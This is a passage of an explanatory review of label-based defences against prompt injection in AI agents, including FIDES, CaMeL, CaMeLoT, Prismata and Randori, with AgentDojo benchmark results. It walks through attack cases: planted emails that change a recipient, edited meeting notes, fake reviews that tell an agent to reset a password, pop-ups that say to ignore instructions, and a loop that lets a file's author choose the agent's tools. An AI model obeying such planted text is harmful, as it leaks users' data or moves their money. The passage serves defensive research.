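A visible field can also be labeled trusted even though an outsider controls its value. In another task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The software showed the model the dates and amounts but hid the descriptions. The model judged one large payment suspicious and changed the password, which the check allowed because the context was still trusted. The amounts were labeled trusted because Costa and colleagues marked a field untrusted only if some attack in the benchmark used it. In practice, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. They can't fit an instruction into it, but under these labels they might be able to trigger a password change.

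Variables also allow a single tool call to contain data with different labels. When the model uses a variable's name as an argument, the software fills in the stored value just before the call, and the value keeps its own label. The call itself, and any argument that the model writes out directly, take the label of the context. Suppose the model requests

send_message(recipient = manager, message = #summary)

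in a trusted context, where the variable holds text drawn from outside emails. The call and the recipient are trusted, and the message is untrusted. A policy can require trust in the first two and accept any message. It would stop the redirected message from the first section, where the recipient's address came from an attacker's email. The basic planner can't support such a policy because it gives every argument the same label.

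### One request, three designs

In the email example from the first section, the user wants the agent to send the manager a summary of recent project emails, one of which contains the attacker's instruction. The policy requires the call and the recipient to be trusted but accepts an untrusted message. The user named the manager as the recipient, so the disclosure is intentional.

| Step | Basic planner | With variables | With variables and a quarantined model |
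|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | Context trusted | Context trusted | Context trusted |
| Read the emails | Context untrusted | Emails in a variable; context trusted | Emails in a variable; context trusted |
| Write the summary | The main model writes it; context untrusted | The main model has to open the variable first; context untrusted | The quarantined model writes it into a second, untrusted variable; context trusted |
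| Send it to the manager | Call, recipient and message untrusted; blocked | Call, recipient and message untrusted; blocked | Call and recipient trusted, message untrusted; sent |

Variables alone are not enough here, because a model has to read the emails to summarise them. If the user had asked the agent to forward the emails unchanged, the model could have passed the first variable to the mail tool without opening it, and the context would still have been trusted when the model made the call.

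With the quarantined model, FIDES completes the original task, but the attacker can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. They point out that a developer could prevent this by also requiring trusted arguments, but then the agent could not send any summary of outside emails.

Microsoft's Agent Framework hides untrusted results by default. The main model then works from summaries, and the developer pays for calls to a second model, although keeping long documents out of the main context saves some of that cost. With hiding turned off, the agent is easier to debug and still has the policy check. However, Microsoft notes that one untrusted bug report then makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report from the context.

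### When the next step depends on the text

Suppose the user asks the agent to read the latest three emails, check whether anyone has requested a meeting, and create a calendar event if so. Whether the agent should call the calendar tool depends on the contents of the emails.

Costa and colleagues use this difference to divide tasks into two kinds. Let D be the set of possible states of the user's data, and for each state d let A(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task. A task is data-independent if

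⋂ A(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data turns out to be. Otherwise it is data-dependent. Summarising emails is data-independent if we count a variable's name as the same argument whatever the variable contains. The agent reads the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the result, and those three calls are right for any mailbox.

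The meeting task is data-dependent, so an agent can't complete it reliably by hiding data alone. Suppose two mailboxes each hold three emails and look the same apart from their hidden text, but only one mailbox contains a meeting request. After the agent reads either mailbox, the main model sees the same variable names. It can't tell whether to create an event or stop, and any choice that is right for one mailbox is wrong for the other. The quarantined model can work out the answer, but that also goes into a variable whose contents the main model can't see.

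FIDES lets the main model open the variable and read that Alice and Charlie want to meet on Friday at three. But this adds the emails to the context, which makes the context untrusted, so the check blocks the calendar call. If the model leaves the variable closed, it keeps the authority to make the call but doesn't have the meeting details.

How much this matters depends on the order of the work, as it did for Biba's program with its three files. An agent can open untrusted emails freely if it only has to answer the user afterwards, because FIDES doesn't count an answer as a consequential action. It can also make the important calls before it reads the emails, if the calls don't depend on them. But the model in FIDES isn't shown the policies, so it may open a variable too early. To address this, Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that shows the model its current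 label and each tool's policy. Before the model opens a variable, they expect it to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. If the model opens one without a person's endorsement, Prudentia opens all the others too, because the context has already lost its trusted label and keeping them hidden would gain nothing.

Data-dependent tasks are much more common in some kinds of work than in others. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents under attack, by hand and classed 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow what it says, for example by scheduling a payment. The integrity policy prevents the agent from following instructions in an untrusted file, even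 when the user has asked it to.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen meet this problem early, because a web page may show the site's own buttons next to comments from strangers, and the agent needs to see the buttons before it can act. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. Its design instead relies on the site itself being trustworthy and masks only the parts written by users, following rules prepared in advance for each type of page. This resembles the way FIDES hides individual fields, and it depends just as much on correct labels. If the rules mask a button by mistake, the agent only loses the use of that button, but if they miss a comment, the attacker's text reaches the planning model and the guarantee fails.

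This masking helps when the agent needs only the trusted part of a page. It doesn't help with the meeting request, where the untrusted text determines the next action. For such tasks, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes or no and let the developer decide whether such a limited answer may guide a consequential call. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email before opening it.

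## How does CaMeL label the values in a program?

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its planning model writes a complete program before any tool runs and never reads what the tools return. In FIDES, by contrast, the model chooses one tool call at a time, so it may have to open an untrusted email before it can choose the next call. The software that runs CaMeL's program labels each value in it separately.

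### The corrupted argument

CaMeL addresses the weakness in Willison's two-model pattern from the first section, where a correct plan can still use an attacker's address. In an example from CaMeL's designers, which Willison (2025) retells in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Anyone who can edit the notes can plant an instruction for the quarantined model to return a different address, and the agent then sends the document there. Willison says he hadn't known about this flaw in his design.

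The attacker in this example doesn't add or change any steps. The control flow is the choice and order of tool calls, and the data flow is the movement of values between them. Splitting the model in two protects only the control flow. CaMeL keeps the split and adds tags and policy checks to protect the data flow.

### From request to program

The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes its program in a restricted form of Python, which the designers chose because language models already write Python well. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

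```
1  notes   = read_notes("last meeting")
2  name    = ask("Which document did Bob request?", notes, Text)
3  address = ask("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
4  doc     = fetch_file(name)
5  send_email(recipient=address, body="As requested", attachment=doc)
```

The function `ask` runs the quarantined model on the notes, and its last argument sets the type of the answer. Line 3 can therefore return only an email address. It can't return a planted sentence, but it could still return the attacker's address, which has the right type.

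A custom interpreter breaks the program into a tree of operations and evaluates them one by one, recording which earlier values went into each result. The language has to be simple enough for this to work. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which presents a rival design, CaMeL's Python doesn't let the planning model define its own functions or use recursion.

Once the program exists, untrusted data can't add anything to it. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), untrusted values may determine which of the planned branches the interpreter takes, but they can't create a new one. If the program contains no call that deletes files, nothing in the notes can make the agent delete a file.

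The arrangement also improves privacy, because the company that hosts the planning model receives the user's request but none of the user's emails or documents. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model might do it on the user's own computer.

### Tags on every value

CaMeL gives every value two tags, called capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains that one tag records the value's sources and the other records its readers, the people who may see it. Developers write rules that tag what each tool returns, and these rules can depend on the data. For a calendar event, the readers might be the user and everyone invited. The event's description is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted otherwise.

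When the program computes a value from other values, the interpreter tags the result with the union of their sources and the intersection of their readers, following the rules from the first section.

Suppose Bob, Carol (an outside contractor) and the user can all read and edit the meeting notes. The user wrote the document that Bob wants and has shared it only with him. To keep the tags short, the table lists only people as sources, not tools.

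| Line | Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `notes` | user, Bob, Carol | user, Bob, Carol |
| 2 | `name` | user, Bob, Carol | user, Bob, Carol |
| 3 | `address` | user, Bob, Carol | user, Bob, Carol |
| 4 | `doc` | user, Bob, Carol | user, Bob |
| 5 | the text "As requested" | user | anyone |

Carol is a source of `doc` even though the user wrote the file, because the notes determined which file the program fetched. Only people who may read both the notes and the file may read `doc`, so its readers are the user and Bob. The text in line 5 counts as the user's because the planning model wrote it after reading only the user's request.

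At line 5, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`. In CaMeL, a policy is a Python function that takes the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. For example, the policy for changing a password denies the call unless the new password comes from a trusted source.

Willison's example email policy requires a trusted recipient. Carol may have written the address in `address`, so the interpreter would stop and ask the user to approve the message. It would stop even if the address were Bob's real one, because the tags would be the same.

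Peters-Gill and colleagues mention a different kind of policy, which forbids sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Under that policy, CaMeL sends the message to Bob without asking the user. If Carol has put her own address in the notes, the check denies the call because she isn't a reader of `doc`. If she has instead replaced the document's name with that of a salary file that only the user may read, the check denies the call because Bob isn't a reader of that file. But if she has named another file that Bob may read, he receives the wrong document. Requiring a trusted attachment would prevent this, but it would also block the right document, because its name came from the same notes.

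### Strict mode

So far, each value has inherited tags only from the values used to compute it. Untrusted data can also affect what an agent does without the program copying any of it, simply by determining which action the program takes. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Suppose the user says, "If Alice's email asks for a meeting, book Friday at three." The planning model might write:

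```
wants = ask("Does this email ask for a meeting?", email, YesNo)
if wants:
    create_event("Meeting with Alice", "Friday 15:00")
```

The title and time come from the user's request, so both arguments are trusted, and a policy that checks them would allow the call. But whoever wrote the email decided whether the meeting was added to the calendar.

In CaMeL's strict mode, the interpreter also adds the tags of the condition to everything inside the branch. If g is the integrity label of the condition and ℓ is the label that a value would otherwise have, then inside the branch the value has the label

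ℓ ⊓ g,

the lower of the two. Here g is untrusted, so the title and time become untrusted as well, and a policy that requires trusted arguments denies the call. Loops work the same way. If the program repeats a step once for each item in an untrusted list, strict mode makes everything inside the loop untrusted.

Branches can leak secrets too. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that emails the word "rich!" to an outsider if an account balance exceeds a threshold. The word itself isn't secret, but the outsider can infer from the email that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL blocks the email because the condition depends on secret data. The same researchers found a variation that gets past the interpreter, which a later section describes.

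Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a similar leak through a loop. If a program requests the same harmless web page n times, where n is a secret number, anyone who can read the server's log can learn n by counting the requests. Tallam and Miller propose that the interpreter switch to strict mode automatically whenever a secret determines how many times a loop runs.

Strict mode makes the agent somewhat less useful. The user explicitly asked for a booking that depended on Alice's email, and the check now blocks that booking. A developer might reasonably accept the implicit flow for a calendar entry and leave strict mode off, but doing so would be riskier if the branch contained a payment.

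### CaMeL and FIDES in Biba's terms

CaMeL's planning model follows something like Biba's "no read down" rule. It works at high integrity and never reads anything lower, so its level never falls. The low-water-mark rule applies to the values in the program. Each line behaves like a new subject that starts at the high level, reads only the values it uses and gives its result the lowest of their levels. In strict mode, a line inside a branch starts at the condition's level instead.

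This largely removes the problem of order in Biba's programs and basic FIDES agents. After reading an attacker's email, a CaMeL program can still pay a bill using an amount and account that the user specified, because the payment doesn't use the variable that holds the email. FIDES can do the same as long as its model doesn't read the variable's contents.

The interpreter handles data at every level without losing authority, much like the programs Fraser exempted from demotion in LOMAC. CaMeL is therefore safe only if the interpreter tracks labels correctly. Garby and colleagues point out that the FIDES researchers proved a theorem about their agent's loop, while CaMeL has no comparable proof that its tracking is sound. Such a proof would be harder for CaMeL because it would have to cover any program the planning model might write.

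### What each design makes difficult

In FIDES, the model chooses each call after seeing the trusted results of the previous ones. CaMeL's planning model must write code to handle a tool's output without seeing any results, even trusted ones, so it has to know the output's format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the tool descriptions in AgentDojo and another benchmark didn't specify the formats. This matters little to an ordinary agent, which can work out the format from the output. For CaMeL agents, the researchers had to describe every tool's output in full before the agents could complete a reasonable share of the tasks.

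CaMeL can still handle some tasks that FIDES classifies as data-dependent. The planning model can write a branch that runs only if Alice asked for a meeting, so it doesn't need that information in advance. The branch can have the quarantined model extract the time, then pass it to the calendar tool if the policy accepts an untrusted time. This works when the planning model can predict the possible cases. It works much less well for open-ended research, where one document may reveal the need for a tool or search that the plan didn't include.

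This foresight is especially hard for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a login page or cookie notice can appear, or a click can fail, at any point. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to this work by having the planning model write a fallback for each situation it can anticipate. Before acting, the program queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, then uses a second query to check whether the answer matches the state expected in the plan. The average program contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL programs in AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran.

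Foerster and colleagues note that both designs work poorly when untrusted data specifies the steps. A FIDES model is no longer allowed to act on a file of instructions once it opens the file, and CaMeL's planning model can't write the steps into its program because it isn't shown them.

The planning model can, however, write a program that runs whatever steps it is given. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policy checks off and gave it a banking task that said to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The model wrote a loop with a case for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent used and in what order. In two trials, a planted instruction succeeded this way. The interpreter followed the plan exactly, but the plan allowed nearly any action the agent could take. In such cases, only the policies on individual tool calls can protect the agent.

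### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to write a policy for each tool that can do harm, and rules for tagging what tools return. Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 policies for the four simulated workplaces in AgentDojo, plus tagging rules for 46 tools that only return information. A company might have hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect that writing a separate Python function for each one would produce duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend a specialised policy language with shared modules, so that a rule such as "share only within the company" appears once and applies to many tools.

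CaMeL's designers count the work of specifying and maintaining policies among its main limitations. This also worries Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He doubts that ordinary users should have to think about such policies, and hopes for well-chosen defaults with a clear interface.

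Asking the user to decide every uncertain case shifts the burden to the user, and a person who has approved twenty harmless emails is likely to approve the twenty-first without reading the address. Tallam and Miller suggest asking less often by sorting actions into tiers. Reading public data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if any argument was untrusted, and sending money or email outside the company would need full checks and stronger approval. They don't report testing these tiers in CaMeL.

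The choice of policies strongly affects how much the agent can do. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of tasks it completed with one of the models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL agents with no policies, partly because any choice would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. Their figures therefore measure what the fixed program achieves without the protection against corrupted arguments that distinguishes CaMeL from Willison's pattern.

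For some tools, nobody can write a useful policy. A rule can check the recipient of a `send_email` call, but an agent that operates a screen issues commands such as "click at this point". The same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out of their version.

### Checking a program before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. If the last of ten steps breaks a policy, the first nine have already happened, and the agent may have sent messages or changed files. Since the whole program exists from the start, software can look for some of these problems before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this.

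It converts the program into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition is a step the program could take next. It then gives every variable a label based on where its value will come from. Text written into the program ranks highest, followed by the user's input, the output of outside tools and the output of the quarantined model. Derived values follow the low-water-mark rule. A standard program called a model checker then searches the possible paths for one that breaks a policy. For example, the formula

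AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

means that in every state on every path, if the program calls the messaging tool, the recipient must be trusted.

In Nikolaou and colleagues' example, a three-line program reads a channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's address in the messages, and sends him a direct message. The checker reports that the third line breaks the rule and returns the path that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT translates this path into plain language and prompts the planning model for a better program. No tool has run yet, so the report can't contain an attacker's text. But if Bob's address exists only in the channel, no rewritten program can satisfy the rule.

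The formulas can also cover a whole sequence of actions, whereas a CaMeL policy applies to one call at a time. A security team could require that an agent never disconnects a computer from the network without prior approval, or that it eventually closes or passes on every incident it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe programs for such a team, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that passed a tainted value to a tool. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL's policies can't express them, so the result shows that the formulas can express more kinds of rules but gives little evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

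CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a particular file. The researchers ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Under both systems, the program failed to do what the user wanted in 22 tasks. Of the remaining 75, the systems agreed on 59, allowing the program in 42 and blocking it in 17. Nine tasks succeeded only under CaMeLoT, and seven only under CaMeL.

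CaMeLoT checks a program before it runs, when the author of a calendar event isn't yet known, so it treats the event's description as tainted even if the user wrote it. CaMeL can check the author during the run. CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions on branches and loops and assumes that the program could go either way, so it may reject a safe program because of a path that would never occur. Programs that pass still run under CaMeL's ordinary checks, which can block them later.

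## How many attacks do these designs stop, and how many tasks do they lose?

Most of the published figures come from the AgentDojo test suite, which *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Its scoring rules therefore affect nearly every claim about how well label-based designs work.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

The suite simulates an office with email, a calendar and files, as well as a bank, a travel-booking service and a Slack workspace. A user task is an ordinary request, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. To stage an attack, the test software puts the attacker's instruction where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and then gives the agent the user task. According to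 *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the suite now has over 900 combinations of user tasks and injection tasks.

Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal, and the task completion rate, which is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. To determine both, ordinary code rather than a language model inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes after the run, for example to see whether money has moved.

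Costa and colleagues found that the scoring code sometimes counted an attack as successful even though a policy check had blocked the tool call. The code also gave credit to an agent that couldn't read any untrusted text for tasks that required reading it. In some of those tasks the agent had guessed correctly, and in others it had stopped for lack of information when doing nothing happened to be right.

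### The attacks on FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to call them. Without policy checks, 160 injections succeeded against the basic planner by AgentDojo's count, which the researchers corrected to 152 after inspecting the cases by hand. With policy checks, the corrected count was zero for both the basic planner and FIDES.

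AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. The researchers discounted a success if a policy had blocked the call, or if the policies permitted the action, as they did for some Slack messages that contained no links and leaked nothing. They also discounted attacks that changed some text without changing what the agent did. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack made the agent take an action its policies forbid, though attacks could still affect its output. Ordinary code enforces the policies, so a zero is expected and mainly confirms that the code works.

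Hiding untrusted text stopped most of the attacks even with the checks off. In that setting, 21 real injections succeeded against FIDES, about as many as the 20 that succeeded against a simple defence in which the model discards the tools it doesn't need before it starts. The full FIDES design lets the model open a variable and read the attacker's text, and without the checks the model can then act on it. No injections succeeded against a version of FIDES that couldn't open its variables.

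AgentDojo's developers described their attacks as relatively simple. That simplicity matters less for a policy check, which ignores wording, than for a defence that tries to recognise malicious text. The policy check depends more on whether the data has the right label.

### Labels chosen to fit the attacks

AgentDojo doesn't label its data as trusted or untrusted, so Costa and colleagues had to assign the labels themselves. They labeled a field untrusted only if some attack in the benchmark used it. If an attack used the body of one email, for example, they treated the bodies of all emails as untrusted.

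The FIDES evaluation labeled a field untrusted if a benchmark attack used it. This rule is clear and others can reproduce it, but it guaranteed that every attack in the test would arrive with an untrusted label. A company deploying FIDES has no list of future attacks to work from. Suppose no benchmark attack used the location of a calendar event. The rule would label the location trusted, so an instruction planted there would enter the context without lowering the context's integrity label, and the policy check would allow the call the attacker wanted. The result of zero successful attacks shows that FIDES enforces correct labels, but it doesn't measure how often a developer would assign the wrong ones.

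The rule probably also lowered completion rates on some tasks and raised them on others. Real mail servers can authenticate many senders, so a company could trust more of its internal email than the researchers did, and its agent could complete more tasks. In one office task, FIDES failed to return a password-reset link because it couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. But a careful bank would label transaction amounts untrusted, which would block the password change that FIDES made in the earlier example.

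### The tasks FIDES loses

The table gives the percentage of user tasks that the agents completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking. Each setting's figure is an average over five runs, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, checks off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
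| Basic planner, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With policy checks on, the basic planner loses half of the tasks it would otherwise complete, and nearly four-fifths of them in Slack. The planner reads an untrusted message early on and then can't act. The travel tasks avoid this problem because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks.

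FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner when both run the same checks. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent, though Costa and colleagues call the overall loss "modest". The office figure may be slightly too high, because they tuned their prompts on office tasks and then reused them in the other settings.

Most of this loss came from adding variables and the quarantined model, which lowered the average from 84.3% to 60.6% before any check could block a call. Turning on the policy checks lowered it by another 10.6 points. GPT-4o mixed up variable names, failed to use the quarantined model, and in one Slack task listed all the channels when the user had already named the right one. That unnecessary call lowered the integrity of its context.

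A better model can fix these mistakes. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES with its checks off was only 6.3 points behind the basic planner. With the checks on, its lead over the basic planner grew from 8 points to 16, and it completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

A better model would help little with the tasks that the policies block. FIDES should be able to complete every data-independent task, and those make up 90% of the travel tasks but only about 56% of the banking tasks. GPT-4o completed 41% of the travel tasks, so a better model could complete many more. It already completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, so to do much better there, a developer would have to relax the policy or let someone endorse the data.

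When the researchers repeated the tasks under attack, FIDES with its checks on still completed about 50% of them on average, while the unprotected agent's average fell from 84% to 72%.

AgentDojo may understate how many tasks label-based designs would lose in everyday use. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on training models to screen agents' actions, describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. Its tasks are longer, require more planning along the way and include helpful instructions from third parties. A strict policy would block the agent from acting on these helpful instructions as well as an attacker's, because both have the same label.

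### Tests with newer models

Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's banking tasks with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. They tested CaMeL and their own agent, Randori. Like CaMeL, Randori writes a program before it reads any untrusted data. It first tries the program on simulated data, where a failed attempt can't taint anything, and then runs it on the real account with label checks always on. The program may endorse certain untrusted values in advance, for instance when the user has asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file.

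The banking suite pairs 16 user tasks with 9 injection tasks, for 144 pairs. Running each pair three times on each of three models gave 1,296 attacked runs, and Randori stopped the attack in all but two. Both failures were repetitions of the same pair under GPT-5.2. In that pair, the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori had endorsed the file's contents, so the checks let the payment through. The researchers also ran versions without endorsement on the other two models, and no attack succeeded.

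The same case turns up in other evaluations. It was one of only two attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in its designers' tests, and they consider it outside their threat model because the agent did exactly what the user asked. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the attacker's text appeared in the answer. According to Garby and colleagues, that also explains the single failure in 1,926 trials of the rival design in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*.

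The labels account for only part of high scores like these. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs, the program for the user's task could not do what the attacker wanted. If the user asks only for a summary of recent transactions, for example, the program contains no payment that an attacker could redirect. Writing the program before reading any untrusted text should defeat such attacks without labels, and it nearly always did. The exceptions were the two runs described earlier, in which CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that could carry out any instructions in a file.

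Labels matter in the other 47 pairs, but even there few attacks were left to stop. With CaMeL's policies off, 5 attacks succeeded in the 622 attacked runs that finished, and none succeeded with the policies on. But turning the policies on also reduced the share of tasks completed in runs without an attack, to 37.5% on both models the researchers tried.

| Tasks completed without an attack (%) | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
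|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7 | not tested | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5 | not tested | 37.5 |
| Randori | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 62.5 | 54.2 |

CaMeL's policies stopped five attacks and prevented the agent from completing nearly half the tasks, but this test probably underestimates their value. It uses a fixed set of attacks from AgentDojo that date from before CaMeL, and AgentDojo's developers listed designs with isolated models among the defences they might add later. An attacker who knew how CaMeL works could target the quarantined model instead, which the policies are designed to stop.

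Randori scores higher than CaMeL perhaps partly because it enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. The comparison also uses only 16 tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 64%, which overlaps with Randori's on the same model.

Still, other work has found a similar drop. Garby and colleagues cite *Language-Based Agent Control*, whose system completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 with policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* says that no secure policy would allow many of the flows these tasks require.

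### When a model assigns the labels

Developers can't label every page a web-browsing agent might visit, so *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a system from UC Berkeley, uses a language model to work out the labels as each page loads. Its tests therefore provide rare evidence about labeling mistakes, which the FIDES test ruled out by design.

In one example, Alice asks an agent to order a bow tie from a shopping site. Eve has posted a product review there with instructions for the agent to reset Alice's password. Every action is a click, so a policy on tool calls helps little, as with the screen-operating agents in the previous section.

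A web page is a tree of nested elements, and Prismata uses that structure to keep Eve's text away from the labeling model. For each button or link, the model receives only Alice's task and the chain of elements from the root of the tree to that button or link, and decides whether the task requires it. Eve's review isn't on the chain that leads to the account settings, so it can't influence the decision to disable them.

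Sometimes untrusted text does lie on the chain, and for those cases Prismata borrows Biba's strict integrity policy. The labeling model works from the outermost element inwards and fixes each element's label before it sees anything inside. If a container has a heading such as "Reviews", everything in it receives an untrusted label and the model doesn't read any further. No element can have a higher label than the one that contains it. Each element e thus receives one permission from the check on Alice's task and another from this procedure, and ordinary code applies the lower:

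cap(e) = min(cap_task(e), cap_Biba(e)).

The code removes content that the task doesn't need and makes other untrusted content read-only. The strict rule applies to the labeling model but not to the shopping agent. If Alice wants the best-reviewed tie, her agent can read the reviews and still press the buy button. FIDES would lower the integrity label of the agent's context after it read them. A fake review can therefore persuade the shopping agent to buy the wrong tie. Villa and colleagues leave such attacks out of their threat model.

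Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% on WebArena, a benchmark that runs working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. The agent tested was based on gpt-5.4-mini. The attacks were pop-ups that offered a shortcut, claimed the task was already complete or told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, for instance by clicking on it. On 20 tasks with attacks adapted to the defence, Prismata cut the success rate to zero from between 65% and 100%, depending on the pop-up.

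With no attack, the agent completed 29.9% of the tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it. Because the agent completed so few tasks to begin with, this 3.3-point drop is a loss of about one in nine. Under attack, Prismata raised completion from 4.5% to 23.0%.

Villa and colleagues also ran attacks from WASP, a benchmark that goes beyond clicking on pop-ups and includes an attempt to change the email address on a user's account. These attacks succeeded once in 42 attempts against the unprotected agent and never with Prismata, so the test provides little evidence of how much the defence helps.

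Villa and colleagues checked the labels by having an expert annotate 20 pages, which took about an hour each, and comparing the expert's labels with those from six models. The expert would also have allowed 98.7% of the elements that GPT-5.4-nano's labels left available to the agent. The same labels withheld about 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed, which makes the agent fail some tasks but doesn't make it less safe. The pages contained no attacks, and the researchers warn that the average can be good even when a button that an attacker needs is wrongly labeled.

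A larger survey of 5,664 pages suggests that the hardest case is rare. Of about 90,000 places where the researchers found untrusted content, only 0.1% were on the path to something clickable with no warning sign before it. Language models also did the labeling in this survey, so the estimate depends partly on the same ability it is meant to check.

This labeling raised the total cost of language-model calls over 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even with heavy reuse of earlier labels. The combined duration of those calls grew about two and a half times, although some ran at the same time.

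### What developers have released

By mid-2026, a few products and frameworks tracked integrity labels, mostly as experiments. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES in its Agent Framework is optional and available only for Python, with a .NET version to follow. If the developer sets it to ask the user about forbidden calls, many tasks that a benchmark would count as lost can continue with the user's approval, but the user is interrupted. The framework also has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. Microsoft recommends using this mode before turning the policies on, to find out how many legitimate calls they would block.

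Microsoft also worked with GitHub on Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. When an experimental setting is on, the agent keeps one label for its whole context, like the basic planner in the FIDES paper. Microsoft says the labeling doesn't yet cover every tool and supports only GitHub's own tool server, which can attach labels to the results it returns. The company has published a gateway that adds labels to results from other servers in transit. Someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels its results, and write or choose a policy for the tool.

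GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically on code repositories, takes a simpler approach that is already on by default for public repositories. GitHub's documentation describes five integrity levels:

merged > approved > unapproved > none > blocked.

Merged code has the highest integrity level, whoever wrote it, because the project has accepted it. Issues and comments from a project's owners, members and collaborators are "approved", those from other contributors are "unapproved", and those from strangers have the level "none". A gateway removes anything below the chosen minimum before the agent sees it. This is Biba's "no read down" rule, so the agent's own level never has to fall. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the filter can only narrow what an agent may read.

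The default minimum for public repositories is "approved", so an agent that sorts bug reports won't see one from a newcomer unless a maintainer intervenes. Private repositories have no filter unless someone sets one. GitHub suggests lowering the minimum to "unapproved" for sorting contributors' reports and to "none" for detecting spam, where the agent has to read what strangers write. At the lowest setting, it tells developers to make sure the agent's output is reviewed before anyone applies it.

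## When may something derived from untrusted input count as trusted again?

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in a file. A supplier wrote the file, so the amount, the account number and any payment request that depends on them are untrusted. A policy that accepts only trusted payment requests therefore blocks the payment. The label is correct and the policy is reasonable, but the user wants the agent to follow the supplier's document.

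More processing can't make untrusted data trusted. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents' memory, as in the designs described earlier, combining an untrusted value with other inputs never raises its integrity label, so web pages from three strangers are still untrusted even if they agree.

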